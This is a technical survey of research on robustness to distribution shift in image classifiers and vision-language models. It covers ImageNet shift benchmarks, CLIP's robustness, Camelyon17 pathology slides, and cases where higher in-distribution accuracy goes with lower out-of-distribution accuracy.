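The straight line between ID and OOD accuracy serves as a baseline: a method makes a model more robust if it raises OOD accuracy above what the line predicts from the model's ID accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) applied this test to 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Most of the methods then in use helped on artificially altered images but did little for unmodified images from new sources. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data. It gave small gains in 2020 and large ones a year later with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web.

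### The models and the test conditions

The collection includes 78 standard models trained only on ImageNet, 86 models that their developers had tried to make robust, and 30 models trained on much more data. Taori and colleagues tested them on seven natural shifts, four of which are changes of dataset. ImageNet-V2 is the rebuilt test set. ObjectNet shows everyday objects from unusual angles and against random backgrounds, and shares 113 classes with ImageNet. The other two, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, consist of single video frames, which YTBB-Robust takes from YouTube videos.

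Two more shifts use the same videos but group each frame with its neighbours, up to ten before it and ten after it, which look nearly identical to a person. A model gets credit only if it classifies all of these frames correctly, so the test measures whether its answers stay correct under tiny natural changes. The seventh shift is ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an ordinary network, ResNet-50, had misclassified.

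The synthetic conditions include 38 kinds of image corruption, such as blur, fog and JPEG compression. They also include a version of the test set repainted in artistic styles, and adversarial examples, which are images with pixel changes chosen to make a model fail but too small for people to notice.

### Effective and relative robustness

Let acc₁ be a model's accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test set, acc₂ its accuracy under the shift, and β(x) the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts from an ordinary accuracy of x. Effective robustness is then

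ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Taori and colleagues fitted the trend on the logit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with ln(p / (1 − p)) and has almost the same shape as the probit scale. The line fitted in percentages for the rebuilt ImageNet test set, β(x) = 1.11x − 20.2, is close enough for a made-up example. Suppose an ordinary network scores 76.0% on ImageNet and 64.2% on ImageNet-V2, as the line predicts, and its developers try three ways of improving it.

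| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0% | 64.2% | 64.2% | 0.0 | – |
| Version A | 66.0% | 58.0% | 53.1% | +4.9 | −6.2 |
| Version B | 80.0% | 68.6% | 68.6% | 0.0 | +4.4 |
| Version C | 78.0% | 70.0% | 66.4% | +3.6 | +5.8 |

Version A has the highest effective robustness but is the worst choice for classifying the new images. The last column is what Taori and colleagues call relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method brings to the model f it starts from:

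τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

A useful method should make both quantities positive, as in version C. Version B is also an improvement, but its higher ImageNet score fully explains the gain.

Effective robustness alone is easy to inflate. If the original network answered at random on half of the images, its accuracy would fall to about 38% on ImageNet and 32% on ImageNet-V2. Standard models with 38% on ImageNet score about 26% on ImageNet-V2, according to the probit line, which fits low accuracies better than a line fitted to plain percentages. Guessing would give the network about six points of effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on the new images by 32 points.

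Adversarial training is a real case that resembles version A. An algorithm repeatedly looks for the small pixel changes that most increase the model's error, and the model learns from the altered images. Neighbouring video frames also differ only slightly, so one would expect this training to help with them. It raised effective robustness by an average of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 points on YTBB-Robust. But adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points on the first set and −0.7 on the second. These networks were steadier from frame to frame than expected from their accuracy on single frames, but that accuracy was so much lower than an ordinary ResNet-50's that the ordinary network still classified more of the worst frames correctly.

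The figures of +6.7 and −8.5 cover slightly different sets of models, because the first includes adversarially trained networks of every type. For ResNet-50 variants alone, the average effective robustness was 4.3 points.

### How well ImageNet accuracy predicts each result

Accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on all four changed datasets, but not equally well. The linear fit for standard models had an r² of 1.00 on ImageNet-V2, 0.95 on ObjectNet, 0.95 on single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.83 on single frames from YTBB-Robust. Taori and colleagues give two possible reasons for the looser fit on YTBB-Robust: its categories match ImageNet's poorly, and the video test sets are small. The mismatch is the better explanation, because ImageNet-Vid-Robust has fewer images than YTBB-Robust (1,109 against 2,530) but a tighter fit.

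The plot of ImageNet-A accuracy against ImageNet accuracy bends at ResNet-50. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A (0.5% for 200 classes). Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight more on ImageNet-A.

The bend comes from how the set was built and from the fact that models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three models score 85%, 90% and 92% on a large pool of photographs, and each is right wherever a weaker one is right. A collector keeps only the photographs that the middle model gets wrong, which are 10% of the pool. The middle model scores zero on these, and so does the weakest, because it is right only where the middle model is right. The strongest scores 20%. Accuracy on the filtered set therefore stays at zero until accuracy on the pool reaches 90%, then rises ten points for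 each additional point on the pool.

In practice, a weaker network would normally get some of the photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies right. The collectors removed many of those cases, including the near misses, by keeping only photographs for which ResNet-50 gave the correct class a probability below 15% (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*). People still recognize about 90% of the remaining photographs.

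A model can therefore score very low on a filtered set only because it resembles the model used for filtering. The same thing happened with Swag, a filtered test of everyday reasoning in text. When Swag appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new language model, BERT, scored 86%. By contrast, later models improved slowly on datasets such as ObjectNet, where the initial drop was smaller.

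### From synthetic to natural shift

Natural test sets are expensive to collect, so researchers would like to use altered images instead. To test whether this works, Taori and colleagues compared each non-standard model's robustness to synthetic shifts with its effective robustness on the changed datasets. The table gives the correlation r, which is 1 for a perfect positive relationship and 0 for none.

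| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Average robustness across many corruptions barely predicted robustness on the two sets of photographs, and was a moderately useful predictor on video frames. Some individual corruptions were better predictors. For example, robustness to brightness changes and to Gaussian blur was more closely related to robustness on the changed datasets. But networks trained on brightened or blurred images had no substantial effective robustness on those datasets, so the correlation does not give developers a method for improving it.

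Robustness often failed to carry over even from one synthetic shift to another. ResNet-50 models trained on one kind of corruption mostly became robust only to that kind. If training on noise doesn't help much with blurred images, it is less surprising that it doesn't help much with a photograph of a chair lying on its side.

There were exceptions on YTBB-Robust. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images gave it an effective robustness of 5.4 points and a relative robustness of 6.3 on single frames, and training on Gaussian noise gave 3.6 and 4.0. Taori and colleagues did not determine why. Online video is heavily compressed, so the altered training images may have resembled the test frames.

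Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, dispute the general conclusion. They collected ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's collectors had told their workers to avoid such pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues also introduced DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through an image-processing network whose weights have been randomly disturbed. They combined it with AugMix, an earlier method that mixes simple alterations of an image. All the models in the table are versions of ResNet-50.

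| Training | ImageNet, same 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 36.1% | 56.0 |
| First trained on ten times as many labelled photographs | 93.0% | 37.2% | 55.8 |
| Random speckle noise | 91.9% | 37.9% | 54.0 |
| Images repainted in artistic styles | 91.1% | 41.5% | 49.6 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% | 45.2 |
| Adversarial training | 74.9% | 31.4% | 43.5 |

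Training with DeepAugment and AugMix raised accuracy on real artworks by 10.7 points without changing accuracy on photographs, so training on synthetic alterations clearly helped with a natural shift. Taori and colleagues confirmed this when they added ImageNet-R to their own tests and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points for the combination. The adversarially trained network has the smallest drop in the table but also the lowest accuracy on ImageNet-R, which is another example of how the drop alone can be misleading.

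Hendrycks and colleagues also gathered 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. Every method that helped on synthetic corruptions helped on these too.

Results on their other two datasets support Taori and colleagues' findings. One dataset contains shop fronts from Google StreetView, with North American images for training. A standard network's error rate was 27.2% on similar images, 28.6% on images from an older camera system and about 28% on images from earlier years, but 56.7% on shops in France. AugMix reduced the error on French shops only to 55.4%, and the other alterations made it slightly worse. The second dataset contains images of clothing that vary in garment size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the garment is hidden. Some methods raised scores under these changes by two or three points, but no more than would be expected from their higher scores on the original distribution.

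The two groups' results are compatible because different shifts change different things about the images. Standard networks rely heavily on texture, such as fur or wood grain, but a cartoon dog has no fur texture. Repainting or distorting the training images makes texture a less reliable clue, so the network learns to use shape more. This helps on ImageNet-R, where the texture changed, but does not teach the network what a French pharmacy looks like. In the Gaussian model of the line, the altered training images would contain information about the direction of the ImageNet-R shift but none about the direction of the shift to French shops. Hendrycks and colleagues call their results a strong validation of synthetic benchmarks. This is fair for texture and blur, but their results on French shops are a counterexample to any broader claim.

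### Larger and more varied training data

Nearly all the accurate models that Taori and colleagues found to have clearly positive effective robustness on the changed datasets had trained on far more data than ImageNet's 1.2 million images. The gains were small. On ImageNet-V2, effective robustness was 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, 1.5 points for networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures, and 1.1 points for a network trained partly on 300 million images collected by Google. With the extra images, this last network's accuracy dropped by 7.5 points instead of 8.6. More data did not always produce a gain, since another network trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.2.

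To test the effect of the amount of training data separately, Taori and colleagues trained networks on fractions of ImageNet ranging from a half down to a thirty-second. They also cut the number of classes from 1,000 to 500, 250 and 125. The smaller training sets lowered accuracy but left every network on the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNet-V2 accuracy. Because they could only shrink ImageNet, the experiment cannot rule out a benefit from much larger datasets.

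Additional data had a far larger effect on ImageNet-R accuracy, but the effect depended on which data was added. The table above shows that ten times as many labelled photographs, from the full ImageNet collection, raised accuracy by about one point. Pretraining a larger network on a billion Instagram pictures raised its accuracy from 42.5% to 75.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Instagram is full of drawings and other artworks, so it is unclear whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for that network.

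### Why CLIP is robust

CLIP raised the same question for a whole class of models. It has two networks, one for images and one for text, that each turn their input into a list of numbers. The networks are trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to produce similar lists for matching pairs and different lists for mismatched ones, using a contrastive loss. To classify a picture, a user writes a short prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose prompt has the list most similar to the picture's. CLIP can do this for ImageNet's classes without training on ImageNet, which is called zero-shot classification.

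CLIP models lost about 6 points between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, while most ImageNet models lost 12. They also had smaller drops on ObjectNet and on drawings. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examines five possible causes of this robustness: the amount of training data, its distribution, captions in training, prompts in testing, and the contrastive loss. It rules out the amount of data based on the earlier experiments with fractions of ImageNet.

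To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They then trained the same type of image network twice on these images, once with the captions, as in CLIP, and once with ordinary class labels. Both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, far below CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness. Since the images were identical, this is strong evidence that captions alone do not make a model robust.

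A second experiment used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures that does produce robust models. Fang and colleagues took a network that had learned from the pictures alone, by matching differently altered copies of the same picture. They then trained it to classify 1.7 million pictures whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class, using that class as the label. This model never processed language, but its effective robustness was similar to that of a CLIP model trained on the full collection. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for the CLIP model.

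The remaining two possible causes, the prompts and the contrastive loss, also failed to explain the robustness. Varying the prompts in over a hundred ways changed effective robustness only as much as mixing in random guesses would. Networks trained on ImageNet with various contrastive losses showed little or no effective robustness.

The remaining explanation is the training distribution. The YFCC experiment supports this directly, because changing the source of the images moved models off the line whether or not they used captions. Fang and colleagues attribute the effect to web images being more diverse, but their experiments compare whole collections and do not vary diversity alone. Captions still matter indirectly, since they allow training on hundreds of millions of varied pictures that nobody has labelled.

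### Test-like images in the training data

Web image collections can also contain pictures much like those in the test sets. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched for such pictures in LAION-400M, a public collection used to train open versions of CLIP, focusing on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings. LAION contained near-copies of 3.1% of the drawings, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP classified 35% of the drawings correctly when LAION had nothing similar, and up to 69% when LAION had a duplicate.

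They then removed 8.3 million of about 200 million training images, so that the closest remaining match to each drawing was no closer than its closest match in ImageNet. After retraining, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. ImageNet-trained models with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%, so CLIP kept about 31 of its 36 points of effective robustness, and near-copies were only a minor cause of that robustness.

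This procedure removes a sketch of a dog if the test set has a very similar one, but leaves millions of other sketches. A year later, members of the same group tested what happens without those other sketches (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of the collection, and still at least 6.4% of the earlier, pruned collection. The comparable figure for ImageNet was 0.4%.

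Researchers trained CLIP on 57 million images classified as natural photographs, and separately on other sets of the same size that contained renditions. Several of the test sets turned out to mix photographs with renditions, so they also removed the misplaced images.

| Training images (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
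| 13 million of them replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when they were filtered out of its training data. The proportion lost was nearly constant for training sets of 4 to 57 million images, so there is no sign that more photographs would close the gap. The true effect may be slightly larger, because some renditions may have remained among the 57 million images. The filtering classifier was set to be correct for 98% of the images it accepted as natural.

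On ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the model trained only on photographs had the same effective robustness as models trained on the full mixture. CLIP's robustness therefore has at least two sources. It does well on drawings largely because it trained on them, so drawings are hardly a domain shift for CLIP. Its success on unusual photographs does not depend on drawings, and must come from something in the web photographs or from how the comparison is made.

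### Comparing models with different training data

The ImageNet test set is in-distribution for the models used to fit the trend line, but it is another unfamiliar dataset for CLIP. A low ImageNet score lowers the accuracy that the line predicts for CLIP under shift, which raises CLIP's effective robustness.

The earlier of the two studies by Mayilvahanan and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They compared CLIP models trained on about 200 million LAION images, with and without ImageNet's training set.

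| Test set | LAION only | LAION and ImageNet | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.1% | 68.7% | +6.5 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 54.2% | 59.7% | +5.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.6% | 50.2% | +1.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 21.7% | 23.3% | +1.7 |
| ObjectNet | 44.8% | 44.0% | −0.8 |

Adding about a million ImageNet pictures greatly improved the model's accuracy on ImageNet and its close copy, but barely changed its accuracy on ObjectNet. If standard models gain roughly a point on ObjectNet for each point on ImageNet, the model's effective robustness on ObjectNet fell by about seven points, although its accuracy there fell by less than one. Effective robustness reflects both how well a model handles objects in odd positions and how closely it has adapted to ImageNet's style. Fang and colleagues cite a related finding by Andreassen and colleagues that pretrained models lose effective robustness almost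 steadily as they train further on the task's own data.

A fairer comparison uses models that were trained on the same task data and differ only in their pretraining. Miller and colleagues did this with iWildCam, a collection of animal photographs taken by camera traps in the wild. A model has to name the species, and the OOD photographs come from traps absent from training, with different angles, lighting and backgrounds. Some models trained on iWildCam from scratch, and others had first trained on ImageNet.

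The pretrained models did better on both familiar and new traps, and their results followed a separate line. That line had an R² of 0.881 across 66 models, while the line for the 63 models trained from scratch had an R² of only 0.536. Effective robustness calculated with the second line as a baseline is therefore uncertain. Among the pretrained models, the relation also changed with weight decay, a training setting that keeps a network's weights small.

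On satellite images, as on CIFAR-10, pretrained models stayed on the ordinary line after further training. Miller and colleagues suggest that pretraining on ImageNet's photographs, which are taken from many angles, makes a network more tolerant of changes in viewpoint. That would help with a new camera trap but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead. They did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the results on renditions, where extra data helped when it contained the kind of variation the shift introduced.

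"In-distribution" is less precise for pretrained models. A pretrained model has seen ImageNet as well as iWildCam, so photographs from a new camera trap may be closer to its total training data than to the iWildCam part alone. For models trained on undisclosed web data, only the developer can check how close a test set is to the training data.

### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests of the many image-text models that have followed CLIP repeat several of the older findings. Jia and colleagues compared 22 such models, including versions of CLIP with additional adversarial training. These versions performed about as well as ordinary CLIP on ImageNet, but worse on ImageNet-A, where they averaged 34.2%, and on photographs of objects with misleading words attached, such as a cat with a label reading "dog". Taori and colleagues had found in 2020 that robustness to calculated pixel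 changes does not carry over to natural images, and this still held for the newer type of model.

SigLIP2, a more recent model from Google, did best on nearly all of these tests. Jia and colleagues suspect its training data were more varied or better chosen. This is a guess, because the finished models they compared also differ in size and training method.

The amount of training data does not fully explain robustness. Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, tested three older models in six fields, including medical images, driving and factory inspection. They asked a language model which corruptions were realistic in each field, then applied those to the images. CLIP was the most robust overall and ALIGN the least, although ALIGN had trained on more than a billion image-text pairs, over twice as many as CLIP. SigLIP,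 the predecessor of SigLIP2, did better than CLIP in some specialized fields, so a ranking from one field may not hold in another.

Newer models attach an image network to a large language model and answer questions about pictures. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 openly available models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families under 133 synthetic alterations. On 869 questions that depend on the image, nine of the models answered 85% to 91% correctly when the pictures were intact. The worst alteration lowered the accuracy of each of these nine by 26 to 34 percentage points. Molmo2-8B had the largest drop, from 88.4% to 54.5%. It scored 40.0% with no picture, so this alteration removed about 70% of the benefit of seeing the image.

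How bad a picture looked to a person was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell. Severe darkening lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 points, while a mild blur like that of frosted glass lowered it by 8.1. The largest drops came from resampling and from stretching the image unevenly. Turning a picture upside down lowered accuracy more than 39 of the 42 other alterations did at their highest strength, probably because nearly all photographs on the web are upright.

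Larger models were not consistently more robust. The worst drop was 26.3 points for the smallest Qwen model and 29.4 for one with more than seven times as many parameters. On a second set of questions, which rely more on reasoning and specialist knowledge, the worst drops were only 6 to 15 points. The intact pictures had added only 7 to 17 points on those questions, so there was less benefit to lose.

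## Tissue slides and chest X-rays from new hospitals

For most of the image shifts described so far, a model's accuracy on familiar data predicted its accuracy on new data well. Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images from five hospitals, is a well-known exception. Miller and colleagues tested models on images from a hospital absent from training, and those with 95% ID accuracy scored between about 50% (chance level) and 95%.

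### Camelyon17

Pathologists examine thin sections of lymph nodes under a microscope to find out whether breast cancer has spread. A laboratory stains each section to make the cells visible, and a scanner turns it into a very large digital image called a slide. The Camelyon17 dataset divides the slides into patches of 96×96 pixels. A model must predict whether the central 32×32 pixels of a patch contain any tissue that pathologists marked as tumour, as they do in half the patches.

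The training set has 302,436 patches from only 30 slides, ten from each of three hospitals. The ID test patches come from the same 30 slides, and the 85,054 OOD test patches come from ten slides made at another hospital. Stains differ between laboratories, and scanners reproduce colours differently. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) reports that the three training hospitals shared one type of scanner, while the other two hospitals each used a different one. The definition of a tumour stays the same, so this is close to a pure X-shift. Some models reach 95% on the new hospital's slides, so the slides are not too hard to classify.

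Miller and colleagues tested several explanations for the scatter. The table gives R² for the straight-line fit, which was above 0.99 on the rebuilt test sets.

| Training on Camelyon17 | R², single runs | R², averages of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Stopped early, using ID data | – | 0.77 |
| Stopped early, using separate OOD data | – | 0.46 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
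| With random colour changes | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Runs of the same model differ in their random seed, which sets the starting weights, among other things. Averaging ten runs removes most of this random variation, but it hardly changed R² under standard training, so differences between runs can't explain most of the scatter between types of model. Pretraining on everyday photographs did not make OOD accuracy more predictable either.

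Randomly changing the colours of the training patches, to imitate the differences between hospitals, had the largest effect. It raised average OOD accuracy considerably and R² to 0.77. Averaging ten runs then raised R² to 0.95, so chance differences between runs accounted for most of the remaining scatter. All these models had fairly high ID accuracy, and weaker ones might not follow the same line. Stopping training early based on ID data also made the results more regular, but Miller and colleagues left open why.

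Near-duplicate images are another possible cause. Patches from one slide resemble each other, so a model that performs poorly on that slide's appearance can misclassify thousands of patches at once. Miller and colleagues tested this only in a simulation with CIFAR-10's airplanes and cats, using test sets of 10,000 images made from altered copies of a smaller number of originals. The linear fit was very poor with one or two originals per class, but R² rose to 0.94 with hundreds. Repetition in the training set mattered much less, and R² was 0.89 with only two originals per class.

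Similarity between the training and ID test images can also weaken the relation between ID and OOD scores. An early version of the camera-trap dataset iWildCam split photographs at random between training and ID test. Cameras take photographs in bursts, so many ID test images closely resembled training images. Nearly all pretrained models had high ID scores on this version, but their OOD scores varied widely. Splitting the photographs by date instead made the relation much clearer. Camelyon17's ID test patches come from the same slides as its training patches, so ID accuracy may partly measure how well a model has learned those 30 slides.

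### Several solutions that fit the training data equally well

Models can have the same in-distribution (ID) accuracy but rely on different features of the images. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. The paper compares this to a system with more unknowns than equations. For example, x + y = 10 has many solutions, and the equation gives no reason to choose x = 3 over x = 8.

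As an invented example, suppose that at the training hospitals both the shape of the cells and the depth of the stain identify 95% of patches correctly. At the new hospital, shape works as well as before but stain depth is useless. A model that judges a share s of the patches by stain, and the rest by shape, has 95% ID accuracy for every value of s. Its accuracy at the new hospital is

(1 − s) · 95% + s · 50%

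This ranges from 95% for a model that uses only shape to 50% for one that uses only stain. The training data alone give no reason to prefer either model. Random colour changes penalize models with a large s by making stain depth unreliable during training.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict between the training data and the intended use. In a well-known example of such a conflict, a skin cancer classifier relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The ink may reflect knowledge that is not visible in the photograph, so the most accurate model on the training source has to use it. Every well-trained model should then fail in much the same way on images without ink. Under underspecification, models that perform equally well on the training source fail to different degrees on new data, as they do on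 Camelyon17.

OOD accuracy can depend even on the random seed. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that ten networks of one type, which Koh and colleagues had trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds, had similar ID accuracies but different OOD accuracies. This is compatible with the table, which averages out variation between runs but keeps the differences between types of model.

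This distinction affects how developers can fix a model. Ignoring the ink in the first kind of example lowers ID accuracy somewhat, but using only shape in the stain example does not. For the stain problem, developers need only a way to recognize a model that relies on shape, such as a test with altered colours.

### When higher ID accuracy means lower OOD accuracy

ID accuracy becomes misleading when a feature improves predictions on familiar data and harms them elsewhere. Teney and colleagues call this misspecification, and they show with a linear model how it arises. The following numbers are illustrative. A model predicts a quantity y from a feature x that has the same relation to y everywhere,

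y = x + e

where e is random noise with variance 1. A second feature is a noisy copy of the answer,

z = y + αn

where n is independent noise with variance 1 and only α changes between hospitals.

A model that uses only x predicts y = x, with an average squared error of 1 everywhere. If α = 1 in training, the best model that uses both features predicts x + ½(z − x) and has an ID error of only 0.5. At a hospital where α has a different value α′, the same model has an error of

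¼ + ¼α′²

For α′ = 3, the model with half the ID error has 2.5 times the OOD error. The second feature still helps if α′ is below √3, or about 1.7, so an unreliable feature reverses the ranking of models only if the shift weakens it enough.

To look for such reversals in real data, Teney and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each of the ten Camelyon17 networks, using ten seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. In nearly every network, slightly higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy among models trained for different lengths of time. The range of ID accuracies was narrow, so this pattern was sometimes visible only in enlarged plots.

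They then trained 24 last layers at a time, with an added penalty for responding to the same features. Across these more varied models, OOD accuracy clearly rose with ID accuracy up to a peak and then fell.

Earlier researchers could easily have missed this because of how they chose their models. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling patterns gave way to a vertical line, with almost equal ID accuracies and widely different OOD accuracies. Researchers who keep only the models with the best ID accuracy can't find a trade-off, because they have discarded the models that would show it.

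Using ordinary training methods, Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns to varying degrees on four of five further datasets, including scientific papers from later years and photographs of birds against misleading backgrounds. They did not estimate how common such patterns are. Methods that add knowledge about tissue images exceed both the highest ID and the highest OOD accuracy in Teney and colleagues' experiments, so the trade-off on Camelyon17 is not inherent to the task.

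OOD accuracy can rise with ID accuracy across networks even if it falls as ID accuracy rises within each one. If better types of network do better on both kinds of data, but each loses OOD accuracy late in training, a plot of many types can slope upwards while each one's own path ends with a fall. A developer could then rely on ID accuracy to choose between types, but not to decide when to stop training.

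Wrong training labels can also cause models with higher ID accuracy to have lower OOD accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* found this pattern with coloured digits, and also tested more than 400 pretrained networks of different types and sizes on satellite images in which the label was correlated with the region. When many training labels were wrong, ID and OOD accuracy were inversely related among models that had learned every label, including the wrong ones. The relation was positive when the labels were clean, and more weakly positive when training stopped before the models had memorized the wrong labels.

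Relevant features point to the correct label, so a model can memorize a wrong one only by giving weight to irrelevant features. Each such weight may do little harm on familiar data, but a shift in many irrelevant features at once can change the answer. For a linear classifier, *Accuracy on the wrong line* gives a lower bound on the probability that a shift turns a correct positive answer into a wrong one. Suppose that k irrelevant features each have a weight of 0.1, that the shift moves each one against the model by 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and that no image has a score above 1. The bound is then

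1 − exp( −(0.05k − 1)² / 0.02k )

It is 12% for 25 irrelevant features, 89% for 50 and over 99.9% for 100. More data can worsen the problem, because a larger training set with the same rate of wrong labels has more of them to memorize. In a simulation, larger noisy training sets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. None of these experiments used medical images, so the role of wrong labels in Camelyon17 is unknown.

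### Searching for images on which better models do worse

Even when better models are more accurate across a whole test set, they can be less accurate on some of its images. In this invented example, 600 of 1,000 images from a new hospital contain a misleading feature that better models have learned to use.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| 400 ordinary images | 50% | 70% | 90% |
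| 600 misleading images | 70% | 65% | 60% |
| All 1,000 images | 62% | 67% | 72% |

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed OODSelect, a method that searches for such images without any information about what they have in common. In their most striking example, they trained 1,800 models on four public collections of chest X-rays to decide whether an X-ray shows any abnormality. The OOD images were 71,433 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a single institution.

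The method starts with a grid that has a row for each model and a column for each OOD image. Each cell is 1 if the model was right about that image and 0 if it was wrong. A model's accuracy on a subset of images is the average of its row over those images' columns. ID accuracies stay fixed whichever subset is chosen.

There are far too many subsets to try them all. Salaudeen and colleagues instead give each image j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and adjust the weights in small steps to make this quantity as low as possible:

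r(s) + λ · (S − Σ s_j)²

Here r(s) is the correlation, across models, between ID accuracy and accuracy on the weighted images, both on the probit scale. S is the desired number of images, and λ controls how strictly the search enforces that number. The weights settle near 0 or 1, and the images with weights near 1 form the subset.

Over all 71,433 X-rays, the correlation was 0.86, so models with higher ID accuracy generally did better. On a chosen subset of 55,000, it was −0.60.

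### Whether the search always succeeds

Even a search for a negative correlation would fail if every model got right all the images that a weaker model got right, as in the ideal case that Mania and Sra used to explain the line. A weaker model could then never score higher than a stronger one, whichever images the search picked.

If models make independent mistakes, however, chance alone can produce a large reversed subset. Suppose two such models are right on 90% and 80% of 1,000 images. Only the stronger is right on 180 images, and only the weaker is right on 80. Removing those 180 images leaves 820, of which the weaker model is right on 800 and the stronger on 720. The ranking is therefore reversed on 82% of the images purely by chance. A subset this large is less likely to arise by chance with hundreds of models, but its size alone is still not good evidence.

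New models provide a better test. If the mistakes were independent, another pair of models with the same overall accuracies would again score about 90% and 80% on those 820 images. Salaudeen and colleagues chose images with 60% of their models, tuned the search with another 20% and calculated the final correlations with the remaining 20%. The reversals persisted, so they can't come from chance mistakes by the models used in the search. On X-rays, the conclusion also held when the networks used to choose images and those used for testing came from different families, though the strength of the correlation changed.

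They also compared the chosen X-rays with random subsets and with those that models most often misclassified.

| Number of X-rays | Correlation, OODSelect | Correlation, random | Correlation, most misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.93 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 7,500 | −0.98 | 0.84 | −0.44 |
| 25,000 | −0.98 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| 40,000 | −0.97 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

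The table gives a correlation of −0.46 for 55,000 images, although Salaudeen and colleagues report −0.60 for the same size elsewhere. The negative correlation is much stronger for somewhat smaller subsets. Random subsets kept the positive relation. For the most misclassified images, the correlation was near zero only at some sizes, although Salaudeen and colleagues describe it as near zero without that limit. With 55,000 of these images, it was as high as for a random subset, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal at that size.

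Wrong labels in the test set could also contribute to the −0.44 for the 7,500 most misclassified X-rays. In a task with two answers, a model that correctly classifies a mislabelled X-ray is marked wrong, so better models score lower on such images. Testing on new models does not rule this out, because good models would all give the same correct answer. Experts would have to relabel some of the chosen images to find out.

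### Results on the other datasets

Salaudeen and colleagues applied the same search to six other test sets. The table shows the largest subset they report with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| OOD test set | Models | All examples | Largest reversed subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Online comments, toxic or not (CivilComments) | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 |
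| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 |
| Objects in photographs (VLCS) | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 |
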